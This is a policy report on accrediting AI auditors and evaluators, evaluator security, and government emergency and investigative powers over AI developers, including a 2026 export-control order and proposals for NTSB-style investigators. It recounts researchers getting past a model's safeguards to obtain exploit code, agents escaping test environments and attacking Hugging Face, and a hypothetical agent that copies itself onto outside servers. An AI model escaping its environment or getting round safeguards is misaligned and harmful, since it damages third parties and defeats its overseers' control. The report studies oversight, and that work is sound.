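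A national accreditation body checks the certifier against ISO/IEC 42006 and the general rules for certifiers. The certifier audits Larkfield's management system, and Larkfield displays the certificate. ISO/IEC 42006 covers matters such as what the audit team must know about AI and how much time an audit needs. The general rules require the certifier's contract to give auditors access to the relevant processes, areas, records and staff. The certifier has a right to inspect only because Larkfield signed that contract, and Larkfield may let the certificate lapse if it no longer wants the audits.

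To issue a certificate of this kind, auditors check that Larkfield has a process for assessing risks and follows it, but they need not test any model. Anthropic obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, before ISO/IEC 42006 existed. The certificate is decent evidence of orderly management, but certification would not have revealed that Claude could reach the internet from a test environment.

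The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups, publishes its own standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. METR's staff contributed to it, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). SecureBio also helped write it and describes how it applies the conditions. SecureBio asks for versions of a model without safety filters and says in its public report if the access was too shallow. It takes no funding that depends on results. Developers may mark confidential business information for removal but may not cut unfavourable findings, and SecureBio tells readers whether the removals affect its conclusions.

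*Audit Cards* (2025), a review of published evaluation reports, found that most omitted the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest, and level and type of access.

No accreditor checks whether an evaluator complies with AEF-1. Evaluators complete a checklist about themselves, and the standard places no duties on developers. AEF-1 mainly helps in negotiation, because an evaluator that has publicly adopted it can say that it does not work on other terms. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter to the frontier developers, cites AEF-1 as one example of terms that should be standardized and enforced, and acknowledges that far more work is needed.

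In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the independence rules have large gaps. AEF-1 covers only jobs that evaluation staff hold with the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, so it misses a job that ended last month or an offer that arrived last week. The journal PNAS, by contrast, asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the checklist correctly recorded no simultaneous employment. Another gap is that AEF-1 forbids the developer under evaluation from controlling the assessor but does not expressly forbid a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's four assessors, although Bak-Coleman notes that nothing published shows that Anthropic has any control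 over it.

The job talks are the more telling example, though they partly count in METR's favour because Bak-Coleman's source for them is METR's own disclosures. AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose relevant conflicts, but it leaves each evaluator to decide what is relevant. From 2029, California's AB 1405 will forbid registered auditors to hold job talks during an audit, and a voluntary standard could adopt the same rule now.

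Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much trust an audit deserves. At level 1, auditors spend a limited time on a particular system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. This is the best of current practice, and the paper recommends it as the baseline for frontier AI generally. At level 2, the paper's near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine the whole organization. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, monitoring would be continuous and auditors could rule out any deception by the company that was large enough to matter.

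A statute or contract could name one of these levels, which would be more precise than "all materials reasonably necessary". An auditor who had promised level 2 could also cite the definition if the developer sent only a summary. But someone would have to enforce the levels, because a firm could otherwise do level 1 work and call it level 2.

That would be one task for the "auditor of auditors" that the same paper proposes. The paper also calls for standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and for cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which would presumably seek accreditation. Their experience is valuable, but the overseer should probably not take its rules from the organizations it will oversee.

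| Scheme | Who vouches for the outsider | What obliges the company to give access | What the outsider can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notified body, AI Act | An authority in a member state | Statute: no certificate, no sale in the EU | Documents, data sets and premises; the model as a last resort |
| Card forensic investigator | PCI Security Standards Council | Network rules in the merchant's contract with its bank | Systems involved in the theft of card data |
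| Red team under DORA | An accreditation body, or a code of conduct that the testers follow | Statute for the bank, contract for its suppliers | Live systems behind critical functions |
| Certifier under ISO/IEC 42006 | National accreditation body | The certification contract | Management records, processes and staff |
| Evaluator that adopts AEF-1 | Nobody but the evaluator | The evaluation contract | Whatever the developer grants |

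### Vetting the security of evaluators

All these schemes assess whether an outsider is competent and independent. Developers also worry about whether the outsider can keep information confidential. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) recount that leak in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They drew on three online workshops and the views of 39 experts, some of them from the developers, and Google supported the project. They rate how much each kind of access adds to each kind of risk. Permission to alter a model's internals is the most dangerous, because a thief with the evaluator's password could plant a lasting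 backdoor. Sending prompts and reading answers is among the safest, though a thief could still use the answers to train a copy of the model.

For security, they recommend screening an evaluator's staff and assessing its "security posture" before granting any access, making passwords expire automatically, and contractually requiring evaluators to destroy data and report breaches. They also found no shared international standard for such access, so an evaluator that works with four developers may have to satisfy four security departments, each with its own questions.

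METR's experience shows why those departments are cautious. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents on 31 August. In March, one of its researchers ran AI agents on a personal server behind a login page. A fault in the app silently disabled the login, and an intruder asked an agent for the key to METR's account with a model developer. Over three weeks, the intruder used credits worth about $600,000. METR did not notice at first, partly because its normal work also uses a huge number of credits, and the free credits had no spending limit.

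The second incident was a failed attack. In May, people who seemed to want access to frontier models probed METR's public systems, tried stolen passwords and sent its staff fraudulent messages. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left an opening into a database of unpublished results, which mistakenly included some output from sensitive models. METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered the opening.

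Developers can fairly cite both incidents. METR already held a SOC 2 Type I report, in which an accountant confirms that a firm's security controls are suitably designed on a given date, and the report did not prevent either incident. But the researcher whose server the thief entered had no access to confidential models, because METR separates its sensitive material from the rest. The thief got only credits for models that anyone can buy. Developers have had worse incidents themselves, so these two justify checking how an evaluator separates its data before giving it sensitive material, but not keeping evaluators out.

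An evaluator's carelessness can also harm people unconnected to the developer. Willison (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed the hack by Meta's model on a misconfiguration at Irregular, the contractor in the Anthropic and OpenAI incidents. No outside body was responsible for inspecting Irregular's test environments. The RUSI taskforce's seven risk categories, which include model theft, stolen passwords and accidental exposure, mainly concern harm to the model and its owner. A standard for evaluators should also cover containment, perhaps with an inspection of the test network before anyone runs a model with hacking skills on it.

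If developers vet outside evaluators themselves, they can use security as a pretext for rejecting critics. Larkfield could reject an evaluator for using the wrong kind of laptop, and outsiders could not tell whether that was the real reason. Vetting by a neutral body would remove most of the suspicion about such rejections, and every developer could accept the same certificate.

### Who may call themselves an auditor

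For now, almost anyone can offer to audit AI. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, and its law requires the auditor to be independent but not to hold a licence or any qualification. Illinois requires auditors to be competent but does not name anyone to judge whether they are. A developer that wants a favourable report can look for a lenient auditor, and the public cannot easily tell a rigorous firm from a new one with no track record.

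*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that developers already control the terms of the most in-depth evaluations, whether they pay the evaluators or only give them access. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the large developers' industry body, recommends outside assessments "where appropriate", and in practice the developer judges what is appropriate. A public licence would at least take part of that decision away from the developer.

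The costs of licensing fall mostly on small evaluators, whom developers would be glad to lose. A large accounting firm can afford insurance, secure offices and management certificates, but two academics and a student cannot. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews research showing that access, legal protection and institutional standing are already unevenly spread, and that people from the Global South are consistently underrepresented among those who evaluate AI's effects on society. A licence that rewarded institutional standing would make these inequalities worse.

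Licensing evaluators is also hard because nobody has yet defined the skill they need. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. An examining board set up now would have to test candidates on methods that may be obsolete in two years, and an evaluator with a better method might fail. By contrast, states began to license accountants only after centuries of bookkeeping.

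An independent security researcher told METR about the flaw that exposed its database, and METR paid a bounty. A rule that reserved all testing for licence holders could have made that researcher's help illegal, which is a small argument for allowing some unlicensed testing.

The two dangers call for different rules, so a legislature can address both. It can license the people whose reports have legal effect, such as the audit that Illinois requires, because courts and customers will rely on those reports. It can leave everyone else free to test public products and publish what they find, ideally with a safe harbour. Europe regulates medical implants in roughly this way. A notified body decides whether an implant may go on sale, but any surgeon may publish a paper saying that it is dangerous. California's registry will draw the same line if its agency reads "covered AI audit" narrowly, but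 under a broad reading, an academic who checks a developer's published promises for a client could need to register.

Funding may matter as much as licensing. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single institution to accredit and fund evaluators, so that accredited groups could also afford to do the work. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. Pooling the money breaks the link between one developer's payment and one auditor's verdict. But the Forum belongs to the developers, and if they also chose who received the money, a licensed auditor who criticised them could be left without work.

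## Emergency powers and accident investigators

Accredited auditors and responders start work after somebody has agreed terms with them. In an emergency, a government may not want to wait for an agreement before it stops a model, works on a company's machines itself, or investigates what went wrong. Each of these actions needs a different legal power, and an agency that holds one usually lacks the others. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced a company to withdraw two models that the department had no right to examine. US accident investigators can enter a crash site and read the airline's records, but they cannot ground an aircraft.

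### The order that took two models offline

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5, but Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, soon found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June and then told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

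The government phoned Anthropic at 1 p.m. the next day and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent a letter, which Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) times at 5:21 p.m. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

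The call came more than four hours before the letter, although Spencer Fane treats the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to comply with the letter. For most of that afternoon, then, Anthropic faced a demand it could lawfully refuse, and it did. The letter changed that, because its requirement took effect immediately and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to the Bloomberg account in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

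Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to the two models anywhere in the world. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, though Lutnick had not ordered it to.

### Whether a prompt is an export

The letter was an "is informed" notice. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, can use such a notice to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for exports that otherwise need none. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says that BIS has used these notices fairly regularly for semiconductor sales to China but had never issued one this broad.

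Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence for an item when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will get it. Lutnick's letter mentioned that risk, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, but Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

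The regulation fits the letter poorly, since it concerns particular countries and the letter covered Canadians as much as Russians. A bigger difficulty is that using a model remotely may not count as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and gets an answer without receiving the weights or the code. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked the power to control it.

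The government has two possible replies. One is distillation, in which a rival extracts some of a model's abilities by training its own model on a large number of the first model's answers. But BIS rules already exclude the finished, machine-readable form of a program from the rule on releases to foreigners in the United States, even though an engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. The better reply comes from Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, who suggests in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that an answer explaining how to build an attack tool could be controlled "technology". That theory would support a ban on particular answers more easily than a ban on the whole model.

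Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face, while Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Both may be right about different parts of the letter. A licence requirement has a solid legal basis for foreign employees who handle the weights but a weak one for ordinary customers, and the requirement for customers caused nearly all the damage.

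The procedure is also in dispute. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

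Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company, sued on 23 June to have the order vacated (The Next Web, 2026). A week later the government lifted the controls, which removed most of what the company wanted a judge to undo. In November, BIS announced a rule on remote access (BIS, 2026), but it concerns advanced chips and servers in foreign data centres and leaves open whether sending a prompt to a model is an export.

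### The price of lifting the controls

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. His letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations. Anthropic's foreign employees could also use it again. On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls in return for Anthropic's commitments to look actively for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on release protocols.

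According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time but also stops more harmless coding work than before. Anthropic also promised government testers early access to models and their safeguards, help from its staff, rapid notice of serious jailbreaks, and significant computing power for government research.

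Neither side has announced an end date for the settlement. In the letter of 30 June, which Spencer Fane quotes, Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or "should circumstances change", but he did not define those circumstances.

The order gave nobody the right to enter Anthropic's offices, read its research files or test its models. Under BIS's *Producing and inspecting records* (2020), officials can ask to inspect and copy the records that the export rules require a company to keep. If the company refuses, they can issue a subpoena and ask a district court to enforce it. Such records would show who received access to a model but not why a safeguard failed. The Export Control Reform Act also lets the department search for and seize controlled items, but that power is for catching illegal exports.

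The government still got a good deal of testing out of the episode. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, examined both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic consented to this testing while the same department was blocking its most valuable products. In effect, the department used its power over exports to bargain for testing that Congress has never authorized it to compel.

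### The FBI's clean-up of private servers

A government needs a stronger power to change something on a private company's machines, as an incident responder would, than to restrict exports. In the United States, the closest thing to such a power is a search warrant.

In early 2021 hackers broke into tens of thousands of mail servers running Microsoft Exchange. They left a web shell, a small program that lets an intruder return, on many of the servers. Most owners removed the shells, some with help, but hundreds remained. On 9 April a federal magistrate judge in Houston authorized the FBI to copy and remove them without asking the owners. FBI staff connected to each web shell using its password, copied it as evidence and sent a command that made the server delete it. The Justice Department announced the operation four days later.

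The FBI did not repair the weakness the hackers had used to enter or look for other malicious programs, so an owner who did nothing afterwards remained exposed.

The warrant rested on Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. A judge can normally authorize searches only in their own district, but since 2016 the rule has allowed one judge to approve remote searches across the country in two situations. The first is when criminals have hidden a computer's location. The second, which applied to the Exchange servers, is when an investigation of computer damage under the CFAA involves damaged machines in at least five districts. The FBI must also show probable cause, describe what it will search and seize, finish within 14 days and make reasonable efforts to give the owners a copy of the warrant.

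Rule 41 mentions searching, seizing and copying, but not deleting. The government's theory was that removing the web shell seized it. That theory is persuasive for a hacking tool that no computer owner wanted, but it would be much less persuasive for an AI model that its developer lawfully owns and wants to keep. The FBI has since used the method again, and in January 2025 the Justice Department said it had removed Chinese spying software from more than 4,000 American computers.

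Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer from earlier sections, is testing an agent that escapes and installs copies of itself on company servers in six districts. The copies resemble the web shells, and a judge could let the FBI delete them if there was probable cause to believe that somebody had committed a computer-damage crime. But if nobody at Larkfield meant the agent to enter those servers, there may be no crime on which to base a warrant.

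A judge rules on a warrant application based on what investigators know when they apply, so the timing may help the FBI. Hugging Face called the FBI in July 2026, before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible, when the attack looked like the work of criminals. A warrant based on that belief would have been easy to justify. It would be harder to justify once OpenAI had explained what happened, although the need might be just as great.

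A warrant would let the FBI seize Larkfield's logs, but it would not make Larkfield's engineers run its systems differently. Prosecutors could ask a court to order their help under the All Writs Act of 1789. They tried this in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to write software to help unlock a terrorist's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI found another way in before an appeal court could settle how far such orders can go.

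The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has little authority over private companies. It can order civilian federal agencies to repair or disconnect their systems, but it responds to incidents at private firms only when they ask. Since 2021 it has been able to subpoena internet providers to identify and warn the owners of vulnerable devices in critical infrastructure. Under a 2022 law, it must write rules requiring critical infrastructure companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and it can subpoena companies that fail to report. Neither power lets its staff log in to a private network or force a company to disconnect its systems.

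### Australia's step-in power

Under Part 3A of Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, which Parliament added in 2021, the government can take control of the response to a serious cyberattack on an important private asset and have its own specialists do the work.

The Minister for Home Affairs must first authorize the intervention. The minister has to be satisfied that an incident has affected, or is likely to affect, a critical infrastructure asset, and that there is a material risk of serious harm to Australia's stability, defence or national security. No existing regulatory system may offer a practical and effective response. The minister can then allow three measures of increasing severity:

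1. The head of the Home Affairs department orders the company to provide information about the incident.
2. The department orders the company to do something, or to stop doing it. The company must be unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps itself, and the order must be proportionate and technically feasible. Disobeying can bring two years in prison.
3. The department asks the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, to intervene directly. Its staff may then access the company's computers, install programs, change or delete data and disconnect machines. The minister may approve this only if an order to the company would not work.

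Direct intervention also needs the agreement of the Prime Minister and the Defence Minister. The home affairs minister must consult the company about orders and interventions unless the delay would defeat their purpose. An authorization lasts at most 20 days, though the minister can issue a new one. The directorate may not use an authorization to counterattack the hackers. Its staff can enter premises, and police officers may force a door for them, but this power does not allow force against people. Afterwards the department must report to a parliamentary committee.

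These safeguards are mostly political. Parliament excluded decisions under Part 3A from the usual statute on judicial review, so a company would have to rely on the courts' constitutional jurisdiction, which is slower and narrower. The companies and technology groups that objected to the bill worried especially that government officials would change networks they did not understand. The worry is reasonable, because people who have never run a system are more likely to break it. The statute partly addresses this risk by making direct intervention the last step. It also protects companies that comply in good faith from lawsuits.

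The Act does not list AI development among its sectors, which include energy, communications, banking, health, and data storage and processing. A data centre can qualify if it mainly serves government bodies, or if its operator knows that it handles business-critical data for the operators of other critical assets. If Larkfield trained a model in a qualifying Sydney data centre, an order to isolate that building could stop Larkfield's work, although the order would be directed at the building's operator.

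Larkfield might come within the Act if it handled a hospital's or bank's sensitive data as a commercial service, or managed part of such a company's systems, but neither would give ministers a general power over its models. The Act also excludes assets outside Australia, and Larkfield keeps its weights in California. A 2024 amendment extended the first two measures to hazards other than cyberattacks, including floods and power failures, but kept direct intervention limited to cyber incidents. An agent breaking into an Australian water company would probably count as a cyber incident, but a model giving someone effective advice on poisoning a reservoir probably would not.

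British legislation has moved in a similar direction without going as far. The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill in November 2025, and the House of Commons gave it a second reading in January 2026. As introduced, it would regulate large data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT, and let regulators designate critical suppliers. Ministers could order regulated companies to take action on national security grounds, with penalties of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover for refusing, but could not send officials to take the action instead.

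The bill does not regulate AI developers as such, but it could cover a developer that runs a large data centre or supplies a service that, for example, a hospital trust depends on. In a catastrophe, ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to make emergency regulations, which can authorize the seizure or destruction of property. These regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case.

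### How American crash investigators work

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and serious accidents in other forms of transport. It has five members, and no more than three may belong to the same political party.

Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board can enter property where an accident happened or where wreckage lies, and do anything necessary to investigate. They must show their credentials and a written notice of their authority, but do not need consent. They can inspect related records, processes and facilities at reasonable hours and test aircraft parts. The board can subpoena witnesses and documents, and a federal court can enforce the subpoena.

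The board has only about 400 staff, so it relies on what it calls the party system. It invites organizations whose people or products were involved in an accident, such as the airline, the engine maker and the pilots' union, to contribute technical experts. Those experts work under the board's investigators and may not release information without the board's approval. Lawyers and insurers cannot take part. The parties see the facts early and can submit proposed findings, but the board alone decides the probable cause.

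A company cannot end a National Transportation Safety Board investigation, whereas an AI developer can withdraw an invitation to METR, though both arrangements depend on the company's engineers. In 2024 Boeing was a party to the board's investigation of a panel that had blown out of an Alaska Airlines plane. The board said Boeing had given journalists unauthorized information about the case, and cut off its access to investigative material.

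Congress also tried to make witnesses more candid by barring the use of any part of a board's accident report as evidence in a civil action for damages over that accident. Lawyers can still use investigators' factual reports and obtain the underlying evidence by other means. The statute does not mention criminal cases. If California's case over the Hugging Face breach had followed a report from such a board, the state could have argued that the bar did not apply because it wants penalties and court orders, not damages.

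The board cannot fine an airline for bad maintenance or order it to change anything. It issues recommendations, to which the Transportation Department must reply within 90 days. If the Attorney General concludes that a crime may have caused an accident, the board gives up its priority and the FBI leads the investigation. An investigator of AI incidents would need a similar rule and would apply it more often, because an escaped agent can look like a hacker until somebody finds out who launched it.

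### Proposals for an AI investigator

METR proposed independent investigations on 28 July 2026, shortly after the Hugging Face breach became public. *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* sets out what outsiders should ask and what access they would need. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR says companies should keep a systematic record of incidents in which agents act against people's intentions and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work.

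METR wants investigators to look for the cause in the model as well as in the defences that failed. They would ask whether particular training runs had rewarded the model's behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fix would deal with it. They would need to run every model involved, recreate similar situations and interview staff. They would also need complete transcripts or the original test environments, and a way to search training data for earlier examples. The most thorough investigations might include ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

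METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early inquiries to establish basic facts. The NTSB similarly publishes a preliminary report after about a month and its conclusions a year or more later. The ablation tests would be much more expensive than most laboratory work on wreckage, because each one requires retraining a model, and probably only the developer has the computers to do that.

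METR's proposal asks companies to cooperate and does not give investigators legal powers. METR's own inquiry at OpenAI, which began the day after publication, fell well short of the proposal's list. LawAI wants legislation. In a Guardian article reported by Common Dreams, its researchers Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena called for a new federal agency to investigate AI companies. According to LawAI, Arnold has also argued that voluntary reports have proven insufficient and called for mandatory incident reporting backed by a power to investigate. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues that no independent institution would have discovered or confirmed the agent incidents of 2026 if the companies had kept quiet. This is true of Anthropic's three incidents, which the two organizations Anthropic reached had missed, but slightly overstated for the OpenAI breach, which Hugging Face noticed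 itself.

The United States has tried to copy the NTSB for computer security. In 2021 President Biden ordered the creation of a Cyber Safety Review Board, with members from government and the security industry. In 2024 the board published a severe report on a theft of officials' email from Microsoft's cloud, which it found Microsoft could have prevented. But the board had no subpoena power, so it depended on companies' cooperation, and it existed only by executive order. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed all its members while they were studying a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks. An AI board that existed only by executive order could be disbanded as easily.

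### What counts as wreckage

After an accident, an airline must preserve the wreckage and all related records, including recordings, until the NTSB takes custody of them or releases them. It may move wreckage only to rescue people, protect the wreckage or protect the public. Concealing part of a crashed aircraft is punishable by up to ten years in prison.

After an accident at an AI developer, most of the evidence would be files rather than physical wreckage. If a developer's agent left its test environment and broke into a medical supplier's systems, investigators would want the exact version of the weights, the agent's transcripts with its raw reasoning, the network logs and the alerts from monitoring systems. They would also need the test environment, including its prompt, software and network settings, because the same model may behave well in a different one. To find the cause in training,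 they would need the training data, the rules for rewarding behaviour and earlier saved versions of the model. Staff messages and approvals would show who had lowered any safeguards and what they expected to happen.

This evidence is in one way much better than an aircraft's, because investigators can copy the weights exactly and rerun the agent many times. But digital evidence, unlike wreckage, can disappear completely. Developers commonly wipe test machines after each run and delete logs on a schedule, and engineers may overwrite a model as they continue to train it. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, so the relevant conversation could be gone if an investigation started later and nobody had suspended deletion.

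The Boeing investigation shows that subpoenas cannot produce records that were never made or no longer exist. Workers had opened the panel at the factory, and nobody had documented the work. By the time investigators wanted the factory's security video, Boeing's system had recorded over it. The board established that bolts were missing but struggled to determine who had left them out.

General American law only partly protects evidence after an AI incident. A company that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, and anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation commits a crime. Neither rule helps much if an engineer wipes a test server as a matter of routine before anyone expects a lawsuit or investigation. California's SB 53 does not require developers to keep a model that caused a critical safety incident. The EU's AI Act comes closer to such a requirement in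 Article 73, under which the provider of a high-risk AI system must inform the authorities before altering it during an investigation in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. The Act's duties for general-purpose models include documenting and reporting serious incidents but do not repeat that rule.

A workable duty to preserve evidence would fall first on the developer, because it has most of the evidence. The duty would start as soon as the developer's staff know of a serious incident. It should also cover the cloud company, any contractor that ran the test, and the victim. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its own forensic analysis, which OpenAI's records could not have entirely replaced. The victim would only have to keep copies, since it needs to rebuild its servers and return to business.

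Containing an incident can conflict with preserving evidence. Cutting Larkfield's agent off from the network protects the public and destroys little evidence. Deleting the agent and its workspace may be unnecessary once the agent is isolated, and the responder could copy them first. A rule modelled on the NTSB's would allow any step urgently needed for safety and require the responder to record what it changed.

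Because of the risk of theft, a board should not take away copies of the weights as the NTSB takes away engines. Investigators could leave the files sealed at Larkfield and record a cryptographic hash of each one, a short number that changes if anybody alters the file. When they came back to test the model, they could recompute the hashes and check that they matched. The hashes would not show whether Larkfield had left out a file at the start, so the investigators would still need logs from other companies for comparison. Larkfield would also have to keep the model usable, or outsiders could not test it, as happened with OpenAI's encrypted model.

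An AI board would also need a definition of an accident. In aviation the term covers deaths, serious injuries and substantial damage to an aircraft, so the aviation board rarely has to debate whether one has happened. METR counted 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions in one report covering a few companies, and most harmed nobody. A board required to investigate them all would do it badly. Serious injury and unauthorized access to a third party's system would be sensible triggers for an investigation, and the board could also choose a few near misses to investigate each year.

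### Speed and the risk of abuse

The four powers differ most in how quickly an official can use them and who can object.

| Power | Who decides | What it allows | Time limit | Check by a court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department's "is informed" letter | The department alone | Blocking exports, including supply to foreigners at home | None | Limited, because Congress exempted most export decisions from ordinary review |
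| Remote-search warrant | A magistrate judge, at the FBI's request | Copying and removing specified files | 14 days | Before the search |
| Australian intervention | Three ministers | Working directly on the asset's computers | 20 days, renewable | Constitutional review only |
| NTSB investigation | The board | Entry, testing, records and testimony | None | When the board asks a court to enforce a subpoena |

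The administration justified the June order by saying that Anthropic had been given a chance to act and had dismissed the warning. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a senior official's complaint about the company's reaction to the finding. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of it would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access. If Amazon's researchers really had unlocked Mythos's full hacking ability for anyone with an account, a delay of a few hours could have been harmful, and no court could have acted in that time.

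The facts that came out later do not support so drastic a step. Anthropic tested eight other models, some much weaker than Fable, and all could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the government's testers praised its original safeguards, and more than 80 security executives signed an open letter against the controls. The order also took Mythos away from the organizations using it to repair their software. If the government had spent a day having CAISI reproduce Amazon's finding, it would probably have changed its decision.

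Officials' remarks since then have made the power look more like a way to discipline companies. In September, Lutnick explained his renewed trust in Anthropic by saying "They've done what we asked" (Axios, 2026, *Lutnick*). In October, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, presented export controls in an interview as a way to rein in AI labs (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). The government did not need a letter to restrict OpenAI, which limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners on request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Companies are likely to agree to such requests after seeing a competitor lose its best products in an evening.

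The Pentagon's separate campaign against Anthropic gives more reason for suspicion. In February and March the administration labelled the company a supply-chain risk and told agencies to stop using its products, after Anthropic had refused to allow its models to be used for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The judge called the government's record "slim" in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and found the measures "illegal and baseless", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Her ruling came about six months after the measures began, although she had blocked some of them earlier. This doesn't prove that the June order was retaliation, since Amazon's report was real and other companies had also called officials. But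 Lutnick published neither evidence nor criteria, so nobody outside the government could tell whether the order was motivated by safety or retaliation.

Speed would also have done little in the more serious incident a month later, because at least a week passed between the agents' first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. An article on the office website of Rep. Lieu, a California Democrat, responds to the escapes by arguing for a kill switch. A switch would be worth having, but somebody must first notice a reason to use it, and an official in Washington would usually hear of an escape after the developer did. Better monitoring and a short deadline for reporting escapes would have saved more time in July than another emergency power.

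Giving one body the power both to halt an AI product and to investigate incidents would make late reporting more likely. An engineer who expects a report to close the company's main product will be tempted to call an incident minor, and Amazon's researchers may hesitate to share their next finding. Pilots and mechanics talk to the NTSB partly because it cannot punish them. This is a good reason to put AI investigators in a separate body, with firm rights to enter and collect evidence but no authority over releases.

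Australia's rules are a better pattern than the June letter for the body that can stop a model. Three ministers can agree within an hour if they have to, and a 20-day limit does not delay action. The FRONTIER Act's proposed orders similarly have a short provisional stage and require written findings before a longer one. EU interim measures also require at least a first finding that the provider has broken the law. The June order had no such stages. Even Anthropic, which says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, asked for a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick wanted to know who decides when a model may return, and in August five senators asked the administration how a company could challenge a restriction. A statute could answer both questions without delaying the first order.
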